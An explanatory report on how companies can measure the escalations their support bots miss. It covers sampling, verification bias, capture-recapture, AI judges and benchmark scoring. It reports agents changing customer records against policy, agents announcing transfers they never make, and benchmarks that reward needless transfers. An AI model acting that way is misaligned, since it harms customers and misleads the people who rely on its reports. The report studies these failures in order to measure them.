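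That same month, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the scheme had only two freelance agents at that point, and that a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries.

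None of this measures missed escalations. The fall in repeat issues could mean that the assistant solved more problems, that customers gave up, or that their questions got easier. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is an unusually frank admission, but it doesn't include how many customers needed a person and failed to reach one. Klarna didn't publish a miss rate for any period, so missed escalations can't be compared over time. The assistant's share of inquiries was also the same in May 2025 as in its first month, so that figure doesn't indicate a decline in quality.

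Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried Klarna's assistant in 2024, found it "underwhelming" but said it passed him to human support quickly. This is only one outside test, but it is some evidence against suppressed escalations. Klarna's case is better evidence that a company can regret focusing on cost than that a deflection target caused missed escalations.

### How fewer transfers can help customers

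Some transfers help no one. *XYEval* (2026) describes a simulated airline customer who demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place. The agent correctly explains that the policy forbids a refund. When the customer gets angry, the agent gives in and transfers the conversation, although it has already concluded that it can't grant an exception. A reviewer might reasonably call this transfer needless, though consumer advocates would defend it if the customer had asked for a person.

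Needless transfers also delay other customers. Suppose ten employees each take six minutes per customer, and the bot sends them 95 customers an hour at random times. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that nobody gives up waiting, gives an average wait of about 10 minutes. If the bot avoids 10 needless transfers an hour, the average wait for the other 85 customers falls to about 2 minutes.

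A shorter wait is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the bot kept the right customers, because the queue shortens just as much if the 10 customers needed an employee's help. The company could also respond to the shorter queue by cutting one of the ten employees, which would bring the average wait back to nearly 10 minutes.

There is some evidence that taking work off employees helps other customers in practice. At Alibaba, for example, chats that humans handled throughout received slightly higher ratings.

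A company can also reduce contacts with employees by persuading customers to use its bot, instead of making employees hard to reach. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about recent experiences with bots and live agents. Bots had resolved 34–42% of requests and live agents 79–87%, though nearly four in five bot users had waited less than a minute. In the researchers' experiments, people avoided the bot even when it would have saved them time on average, partly because they disliked the risk of a transfer. More people chose the bot when they could see average waiting times. When waits were short, more also chose it if it stated what it couldn't handle. The researchers estimate that such changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy centre.

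### Telling improvement from suppression

The most useful comparison is the miss rate before and after a company changes its target. The customers' problems have to be the same in both periods, or the company has to adjust for the difference. Suppose the hypothetical company raises its target just as a billing problem ends and a busy delivery season begins:

| | Needed a person before | Missed before | Needed a person after | Missed after |
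|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Billing | 1,200 | 480 (40%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Deliveries | 800 | 120 (15%) | 1,600 | 320 (20%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 2,000 | 520 (26%) |

Under the new target, the bot misses a larger share of customers with each kind of problem, even though the overall miss rate has fallen from 30% to 26%. The overall rate fell because the mix of problems changed. If the mix had stayed the same, the bot would have missed 50% of 1,200 billing customers and 20% of 800 delivery customers, or 760 in all, for an adjusted miss rate of 38%.

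Reviewers should use the same rubric for both periods and shouldn't know which period a conversation comes from. The company should also report misses per 10,000 conversations, because a better bot can reduce the number of customers who need a person. If the number who need one falls from 2,000 to 1,000 and the miss rate stays at 30%, misses fall from 600 to 300, an improvement the miss rate alone wouldn't show.

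Airbnb's replacement of its support assistant is a good example of how to check a fall in escalations. In the old system, one language model made the decisions and wrote the replies, so it could offer a person without deciding to transfer anyone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe a new system in which one model decides whether to escalate and another writes the reply. They first ran the same customer messages through both systems, then randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old one and 1,346 to the new one:

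| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies that sent a customer to a person on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offered a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Rate of actual handoffs to employees | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Handoffs barely changed, and in the replayed messages, the new system still escalated nearly all the cases that the old one had sent to a person. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence against a rise in missed escalations, although the first two rows alone would look like suppression. They also send safety-related messages to employees regardless of the model's output, and contact some customers after reviewing flagged conversations.

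The evidence isn't conclusive, however. If the handoff rate counts each user once, a test of this size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2 percentage points. The rate could also stay steady while the mix of customers who reach a human changes. Replays can't show how a customer would have responded to the new system's reply. Airbnb also changed its whole assistant, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't have isolated the effect of a deflection target.

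To test whether a higher deflection target causes missed escalations, a company could randomly assign customers to two versions of the bot, one tuned for 80% containment and the other for 88%, while keeping the underlying model and staffing the same. Reviewers could then compare the misses in each group. If the company can't randomize, it could raise the target for one team before the others and later restore the old target. If that team's miss rate rose with the target and fell again afterwards, while the other teams' rates stayed level, the change would be hard to explain by anything other than the target.

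## How many contained conversations must people read?

To compare two deflection targets, a company has to read conversations and count the missed escalations under each. The hypothetical company can't read all 8,000 conversations that stay with its bot each month, but a random sample of about 400 is enough to estimate the miss rate roughly. Detecting a change between two months takes more, and ruling out rare but serious failures can take thousands. If the sample is badly chosen, the result will be wrong, and reading more conversations chosen the same way won't fix it.

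### Verification bias

Many reviewers read only the conversations that come to their attention, usually because an employee took over or a customer complained. Suppose the hypothetical company's reviewers read all 2,000 escalated conversations and find 1,400 that needed a person. They also read 100 contained conversations that drew complaints and find 60 misses. They would then count 1,460 customers who needed a person, 60 of whom didn't reach one, and calculate a miss rate of 4%, when the true rate is 30%. If they instead assumed that 60% of all 8,000 contained conversations were misses, they would get 4,800, which is eight times the true number.

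Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the classic analysis of it in 1983. It arises when doctors check the true condition mainly of patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer:

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
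|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found among them represent about 50. After the same adjustment to the first row, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction, which Begg and Greenes devised, assumes that only the scan result affected who got a biopsy. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if doctors also used other information, the estimated disease rate among patients with a given test result will be wrong too. Complaints cause the same problem in customer support, because customers complain when something has gone wrong. The 100 complaints therefore can't represent the other 7,900 contained conversations, whatever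 weight the company gives them.

This mistake, called verification bias, is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A subtler version is to judge the two groups by different standards, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says can make a test look better than it is. A company does this if it uses employees' verdicts for escalated conversations but assumes contained customers were fine unless they came back.

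Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, however many escalated conversations people read, the labels can't rule out that every contained conversation needed a person.

### Sampling the contained conversations

Lawyers face the same problem with documents. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of files for relevant ones, and software helps decide which files people should read. To check what the search missed, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded files (the "null set"). This is an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate, as the law firm Hunton explains. For a support bot, the contained conversations correspond to the null set, and the elusion rate is the false omission rate.

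In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, one company sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, according to a decision published by FindLaw. That suggests the full null set contained about 490 relevant documents. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found, which the elusion rate doesn't measure.

Suppose the support company's reviewers read a random 400 of its 8,000 contained conversations and find 30 misses, or 7.5%. A different 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the company also needs an interval. A good choice for proportions is the Wilson interval:

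[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of misses in the sample, *n* is the number of conversations read, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 5.3% to 10.5%, or 424 to 840 misses among all 8,000. If another 1,400 customers needed a person and reached one, the miss rate is between 424 ÷ 1,824 = 23% and 840 ÷ 2,240 = 38%.

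Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Conversations read | Misses found | False omission rate (95% interval) | Misses among all 8,000 | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 15 | 4.6–12.0% | 368–960 | 21–41% |
| 400 | 30 | 5.3–10.5% | 424–840 | 23–38% |
| 1,600 | 120 | 6.3–8.9% | 505–712 | 27–34% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as much reading. At three minutes a conversation, 400 conversations would take one reviewer 20 hours, and 1,600 would take 80. The size of the company hardly matters, because one with 100 times as many conversations and the same rates would get the same precision from reading 400.

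The margin of error for the false omission rate doesn't carry over to the miss rate. With 400 conversations, the interval is 5 percentage points wide for the false omission rate and about 14 for the miss rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes legal vendors for implying that a sample's stated margin of error also applies to recall (100% minus the miss rate). Lawyers developed what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that number gives a 2% margin on the elusion rate. That margin isn't much use if only 1% of a huge discarded pile is relevant.

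Reporting an estimate without an interval also rewards companies for reading fewer conversations. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to take a small sample, since it may contain no misses. If the hypothetical company's reviewers read only 20 contained conversations, they have a 21% chance of finding no misses and reporting that the bot missed no escalations.

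A sample of 400 is also too small to monitor the bot reliably from month to month. In the first section's example, the false omission rate rose from 7.5% to 11.8% when the company raised containment from 80% to 88%. If people read 400 contained conversations each month, the company would have only about a 55% chance of detecting that rise. For an 80% chance, they would need to read about 730 each month.

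Each check also needs a new sample. If developers fix the bot's behaviour in the 30 missed conversations and then test it on the same 400, it may well pass them all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule out this reuse, because developers can't certify a system with the labels they used to improve it.

### Why the escalated conversations need a sample too

The company also has to estimate the number of correct escalations (1,400 here). Employees may judge those chats by different standards, so the reviewers should judge a sample of them using the same rubric as for contained chats.

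In Webber's simulations of legal searches, spending about 20% of the reading on documents that the search retrieved and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall. For the support company, that split means reading 100 escalated conversations along with the 400 contained ones. If 70 of the 100 needed a person, the number of right escalations is between about 1,210 and 1,560. Combining the extremes of both intervals gives a miss rate between 21% and 41%, a range not much wider than before. But escalation precision remains uncertain, between 60% and 78%.

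Legal reviews show how misleading an elusion test can be on its own. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, had barristers search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. An independent reviewer then judged samples from every pile without seeing the barristers' decisions. On five of the six topics with both measures, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst case, it gave 91% instead of 55%. (On the sixth topic, it was 14 points too low.)

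The researchers give two reasons for the inflated results. The elusion calculation counts every document the first reviewers marked relevant as correctly marked. The same reviewers also often read the elusion sample, knowing that it isn't supposed to contain anything relevant. Two of the five authors developed the search tool that won the study's main comparison, so they had an interest in criticizing the rival product's recommended test. Still, a support company can easily avoid both sources of inflation by mixing escalated and contained conversations and showing reviewers only the part before any handoff.

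A sample can also leave out the misses if it's drawn from only part of the collection. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a team of 24 searched 45,004 documents about opioids. A sample of the documents its software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the team appeared to have found 100% of the relevant ones. A random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. The team had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant, so the first sample excluded them.

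Courts have started to insist on broader samples. In lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, judges rejected plans to test only the unread pile. They required samples of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody had read. (The article's author has advised plaintiffs in both cases.)

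A support company can similarly overlook missed escalations in transfers that no employee joined and chats that the software removed as spam. If the log counts those transfers as escalated and omits the removed chats, a sample of "contained" conversations will miss both.

A 95% interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes, however large the sample. The Redgrave study measured everything against one expert's judgment. When the researchers showed him an AI tool's reasons for disagreeing with some of his labels, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. If those changes were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. As Cameron notes, the AI's reasons may instead have persuaded him of something false.

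### Rare and serious misses

If reviewers read 300 contained conversations and find no ignored reports of fraud, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 80 customers a month. The calculation is short. If a share *r* of conversations contain such a miss, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, that chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 300. The quick version is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* when reviewers find nothing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari list the exact numbers:

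| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Conversations to read, with no misses found |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If the reviewers find even one miss in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

Now suppose the bot ignores a report of fraud in one of every 1,000 contained conversations, or 8 a month. A sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. To rule out 8 or more, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 of the 8,000 and find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no procedure can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are, even if reviewers choose what to read next based on what they have already found.

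The verification-bias correction does not avoid this problem. In Cronin and Vickers' cancer example, the scan's estimated success rate is 77% if two of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find cancer, and 87% if only one does. In a published study of a test for cervical cancer, a single missed case would have reduced the corrected rate from 100% to 70%.

For fraud, it makes sense to search every contained conversation for words like "stolen" and "didn't authorize" and read all the matches. This finds customers whom the company can still help. But it gives only a minimum count, because some customers describe fraud without using any of those words.

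### Reading more where misses are likely

The same kind of search can make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose the company flags 1,000 of its contained conversations because the customer asked for a person, came back about the same issue or mentioned fraud. These contain 500 of the 600 misses, and the other 7,000 contain 100. In a stratified sample, reviewers take a separate random sample from each group:

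| | Conversations | Misses | Read | Standard error of the estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 7,000 | 100 | 250 | 53 |
| Stratified total | 8,000 | 600 | 400 | 67 |
| Simple random sample | 8,000 | 600 | 400 | 105 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. For each group, it is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *N* is the size of the group, *p* the share of misses in it, and *n* the number of conversations read. The company combines the two groups' errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 conversations to match the stratified sample's standard error.

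Reviewers should read more conversations from groups that are large or where the outcome is hard to predict. The ideal split is proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives almost exactly 150 and 250 here. The company won't know *p* in advance, but last month's results usually give a good enough estimate.

It must then weight the results. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 1,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 6.7 conversations, and each of the others represents 28. If the reviewers find 75 misses in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is 500 + 112 = 612 misses. Without the weights, the estimate from 79 misses in 400 conversations would be 1,580.

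The unflagged group is worth reading even though reviewers will find only three or four misses in 250 conversations, because those few represent about 100 customers. Reading it also shows whether the flags still work. If customers started using new words for their problems and the flagged group contained only 300 of the 600 misses, a company that read only that group would see misses fall from 500 to 300 and report a 40% improvement.

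Confidence intervals need care when they are based on small counts from a large group. Webber re-examined a legal search competition in which the organizers had only sparsely sampled the documents that no team retrieved. The usual method, which adds and subtracts the same margin, gave one team an upper limit of 107% for its recall. Webber recommends simulating many plausible totals for each group and taking the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

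An AI judge's labels can also serve as flags, though counting misses directly from those labels requires a correction for the judge's errors.

### Estimating the misses that nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The US Census Bureau reports that it has used the method since 1980 to check the census against an independent survey (Mule, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Capture/Recapture Estimation Using Census and Administrative Data*).

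Suppose the company has two detectors. One flags customers who return about the same issue, and the other flags customers who asked for a person. Reviewers read everything that either detector flags and confirm 200 misses from the first and 150 from the second, with 60 on both lists. The second detector therefore caught 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all misses, its 150 imply a total of 500:

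total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500.

The two detectors found 290 different misses between them, so about 210 remain.

But the company really has 600. The estimate is too low because both detectors are better at catching the same obvious cases:

| | Actual misses | First detector | Second detector | Both | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 200 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 200 |
| Subtle | 400 | 100 | 60 | 15 | 400 |
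| All together | 600 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

Within each row, the detectors are independent and the estimate is right. In the combined figures, they overlap more than independent detectors would, because a customer angry enough to demand a person is also more likely to come back. This makes the second detector seem to catch a larger share of all misses than it does, so the estimate is too low. The usual 95% margin is about 80 either way, and even the top of the range, about 580, is below the true total.

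Estimating obvious and subtle misses separately would fix this example, but a company rarely knows how to divide them. There may also be misses that neither detector can catch, such as when a customer believes a false promise of a refund and never writes again. The estimate can also be too high. If one detector worked mostly on chats and the other mostly on phone calls, they would catch few of the same misses, even if each caught most of the misses on its own channel.

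Legal researchers have adapted the idea to estimate how many relevant documents a search has yet to find. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results in simulations, but the method needed a special sampling procedure. A support company can use two detectors it already has to check the estimate from a random sample with little extra work, but they are a poor replacement for the sample. If the capture–recapture estimate is 500 misses and the sample estimate is 600, the sample estimate is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on how the detectors behave.

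### What a published miss rate should state

A published miss rate should come with the definition of a miss, including the rubric version, the dates covered, and any exclusions. Exclusions can lower the rate even when the bot hasn't changed. For example, if the company leaves out 1,000 chats in which the customer quit before the bot's first answer, and 100 of those customers needed a person, the miss rate could fall from 30% to 26%.

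The company should state how many conversations reviewers read from each group, how it chose and weighted them, and whether the reviewers knew which ones the bot had escalated. The interval should be for the miss rate, not just the false omission rate.

Results by issue and customer group need larger samples than the overall figure. If 5% of contained customers write in Spanish, a random 400 will include about 20 of them. Even if reviewers find no misses among those 20, the bot could be failing up to 14% of contained Spanish-speaking customers. To bring that limit below 5%, reviewers would have to read at least 59 of these customers' conversations, and more if they found any misses. The company can sample extra conversations from small groups, as long as it weights each group by its true share when calculating the overall rate. If it can't read enough conversations from a group, it should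 publish the wide interval instead of leaving the group out.

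## Can an AI judge find the missed escalations?

An AI judge is a language model that reads a finished conversation and labels it. It could check all 8,000 conversations that stay with the hypothetical company's bot each month, which would take people 400 hours at three minutes each. But judges make too many mistakes for a company to simply count their labels, and only human labels can show how many mistakes they make.

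### The case for an AI judge

An AI judge applies one rubric to every conversation and could catch a fault the day it appears. It also covers small groups, such as the Spanish-speaking customers who barely appear in a random sample.

Careful human review can take much longer than three minutes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), annotators needed 24 to 36 minutes per case, partly because they compared each phone conversation with a text version and an ideal one.

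Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge and human annotators checked AI-written summaries of 522 support cases. Measured against an expert auditor's labels, the judge did better than the annotators on almost every metric and worked about 15 times faster. But checking summaries suits an AI judge because everything it needs is in the conversation. Whether a customer needed a person can depend on what an employee could have done, which the conversation may not show.

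### How SCOPE builds a judge

The simplest judge is a prompt containing the company's policy, the conversation and a request for a verdict. *SCOPE* instead turns the policy into narrow questions that a cheap model can answer. In its escalation test, a handoff is warranted if the customer raises the same unresolved problem at least three times. The program works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole conversation and answers whether the customer did so.
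2. It then reads only the bot's last reply and answers whether that reply connects the customer with a human. A support ticket that a specialist will handle counts, but a phone number doesn't.
3. Ordinary code compares the answers. The conversation passes if both are yes or both are no.

Asking the two questions separately also shows which kind of error the bot made. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the bot missed an escalation. If the answers are reversed, it escalated needlessly.

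A stronger model writes the questions and revises them when the program gets labelled conversations wrong. Other models invent conversations meant to expose gaps between the questions and the policy. In one, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived, learns that someone has signed for it, and asks twice more. Under the policy, the second request doesn't count as a repeat because it came with new information. An early version of the program counted it and wrongly reported a missed escalation. Many human reviewers would also report one, since the customer asked for the same refund three times.

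The researchers tested the finished programs on 286 dialogues:

| Model, without reasoning | Accuracy with the whole policy in one prompt | Accuracy with *SCOPE* |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |

Two stronger models that could reason at length, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 89% and 78% with the whole policy in one prompt. By the researchers' estimate, running the narrow questions on an inexpensive model costs about a forty-sixth as much as using Gemini 3.1 Pro. (A rival method for generating such programs did slightly better than *SCOPE* with both of the small GPT models.)

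A company can't calculate how many missed escalations the judge would find from its 95% accuracy alone. Of the 142 test dialogues that ended without a handoff, 69 (49%) were missed escalations, compared with 7.5% at the hypothetical company. At 95% accuracy, the judge would make about 14 errors across all the test dialogues. If those errors were spread evenly, the judge would find 570 of the company's 600 missed escalations and raise 370 false alarms. If all 14 were among the 69 missed escalations, it would find only 80% of the company's misses. If all 14 were among the 73 dialogues that rightly ended without a handoff, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms.

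The policy also covers only one reason for needing a person. If a customer reports a stolen card once, gets a useless answer and leaves, the conversation would pass this test.

### What judges get wrong

AI judges can be inconsistent even when a transfer is correct. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p2*, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judge simulated support conversations. In some, a phone company's agent found that the customer's SIM card was locked, which it couldn't fix, and correctly transferred the customer. Under identical prompts, the judges passed some of these conversations because the transfer was appropriate and failed similar ones because the agent hadn't solved the problem itself.

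The researchers rewrote the GPT-4.1 judge's prompt to say that a locked SIM justifies a transfer. That settled two cases, but three still got contradictory verdicts. As a judge, GPT-5 accepted most transfers, including some it should have failed, and its pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. Purwar and Choudhary argue that the inconsistency affects hard tasks most, because those are the most likely to need a human, though they don't measure this separately. If they are right, a judge is least reliable for the customers a company most needs to find.

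A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a test in which agents handled 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations, 120 of which were labelled by two people. A GPT-4.1-mini judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. But when judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, it wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all conversations. People would have failed about 43%, so the judge caught about one bad conversation in 13.

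In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had changed a customer's records when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. People judged another 55 to be correct in every respect. Im compared several judges with a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when it should have:

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
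|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving the stronger model the policy made it catch every forbidden change, but it also marked most of the good conversations as failures. The simple rule also caught every forbidden change and marked only 2 good conversations as failures, without using a language model. However, someone must specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. A support company could do this for refunds and cancellations, then flag contained conversations in which the customer was entitled to one but the records don't show it.

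None of these conversations tested whether a customer needed a person. But a judge that passes a bot that fails politely will probably also pass a chat in which the bot apologizes and the customer gives up.

An AI judge's reliability depends on what it is rating. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judges with human annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Judges and people gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. But the judges' average telecom scores for whether the customer achieved their goal after a speech-recognition error were roughly four to nine times the human averages. This measure is the closest to a missed escalation, and the one the annotators disagreed on most. At NatWest, a model's ratings of empathy and frustration matched the experts' only about 60% of the time.

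AI judges do much better when they are given a description of a good outcome. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge with grading notes for each task reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with human raters, though the researchers inflated these figures by counting cases that the raters found ambiguous as agreement. Real customer requests don't come with grading notes, but a company could write notes for the most common ones.

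Incomplete logs cause errors that a better model may not fix. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports 87% agreement between people and a language model on customers' sentiment, but it also describes a case where the two disagreed about a worker's effort. A customer who couldn't pay for an order sent a screenshot, but the log contained neither the image nor the worker's last reply. The model gave the worker no credit for being proactive, while the human rater inferred from the rest of the chat that the worker deserved some.

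### How benchmarks score a transfer

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for judging a company's own conversations, because most of their scoring barely measures whether a transfer was right. In tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. For airline and retail tasks, the main check is whether the final database matches the correct one. A transfer doesn't change the database, so an agent that transfers the customer instead of making a required change fails. But an agent that transfers the customer needlessly can usually pass if the right response also changes nothing, such as refusing a refund.

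*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

A transfer can even determine whether a conversation gets graded. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard that runs tau-bench's airline tasks. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and a transfer ends it. One general-purpose agent often sent a closing message instead, which usually didn't end the conversation. The leaderboard therefore graded only 51% of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Grading them all raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap with a rival. Before that correction, the agent could score zero for correctly refusing a request and saying goodbye, even though it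 could pass by transferring the customer needlessly.

Newer versions have added some checks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of tau2-bench has a language model check statements about the conversation in only 40 of the 114 retail tasks. Airline tasks are still scored on the database and any required text. Telecom tasks are scored on the final state of the simulated environment, and 20 of the 114 also require particular actions.

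*MemComposer* (2026), a paper on giving agents a memory, includes a judge's rubric that handles transfers better. It accepts a transfer if the agent both makes and announces it, including when the customer insists on a supervisor. A transfer that the agent announces but never makes counts as fake. The rubric also separates agents that did the right thing from those that passed only because the task required no change. A judge of real support chats needs the same access to the transfer log, because the wording of replies is a poor guide to who reached an employee. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that offers to connect customers with a person fell by about three quarters while actual handoffs barely changed.

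### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can still get a good estimate from unreliable labels. It needs two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of missed escalations that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of rightly contained conversations that it doesn't flag.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95. Among the hypothetical company's 8,000 contained conversations, it would flag 480 of the 600 missed escalations and 370 of the other 7,400 conversations. Those 850 flags are 10.6% of contained conversations, but the actual false omission rate is 7.5%. The judge would flag 5% of contained conversations even if the bot had missed no escalations.

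Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. For missed escalations, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate, and the denominator adjusts for the misses the judge overlooks. The result here is (0.106 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 7.5%.

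The denominator measures how well the judge separates the two groups. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than flagging conversations at random. Im's figures for GPT-4.1-mini give a denominator of only about 0.04, so the formula would magnify small errors in the measured rates more than twentyfold, and no correction could make this judge's results reliable.

The corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

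[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₀ − 1)²,

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* conversations, *θ* the corrected rate, *s*₁ the sensitivity and *s*₀ the specificity. People have labelled *m*₁ misses and *m*₀ rightly contained conversations to measure those two rates. If they label a random 400, they will find about 30 misses and 370 others. The 95% interval is then about 7.5% plus or minus 3.2 percentage points.

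This is worse than ignoring the judge, because the 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, where human labels alone would have been more precise for all seven judges. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise than human labels alone, even with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

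### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human result and adjusts it according to how typical the sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate in the sample).

In the original version, *λ* is 1. Suppose reviewers find 34 misses in 400 random contained conversations, or 8.5%, and the judge flags 46 of the same 400, or 11.5%. Across all 8,000 contained conversations, it flags 10.6%. The sample seems to contain slightly more misses than usual, so the estimate falls to 8.5 + 10.6 − 11.5 = 7.6%. The judge's false alarms don't bias the result because they raise both of its rates equally.

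A later version, PPI++, chooses the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.55 for this judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that *λ* approaches zero as the judge gets worse, leaving only the human result.

The company can also use the judge to decide what people read. It would draw separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged conversations and weight the results, as with the stratified sample in the previous section. With this judge, reviewers should read about 126 flagged conversations and 274 others. The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when people label 400 conversations and the true rate is 7.5%:

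| Method | Judge with 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.2 | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best *λ* | ±2.0 | ±1.3 |
| Human labels, sampled using the judge's flags | ±1.6 | ±1.1 |

The last method is the best choice for most companies. Its estimate comes entirely from human labels, so if the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. The flags are also useful for helping customers. Reading all 850 flagged conversations would find 480 people who needed an employee, compared with about 64 in a random 850.

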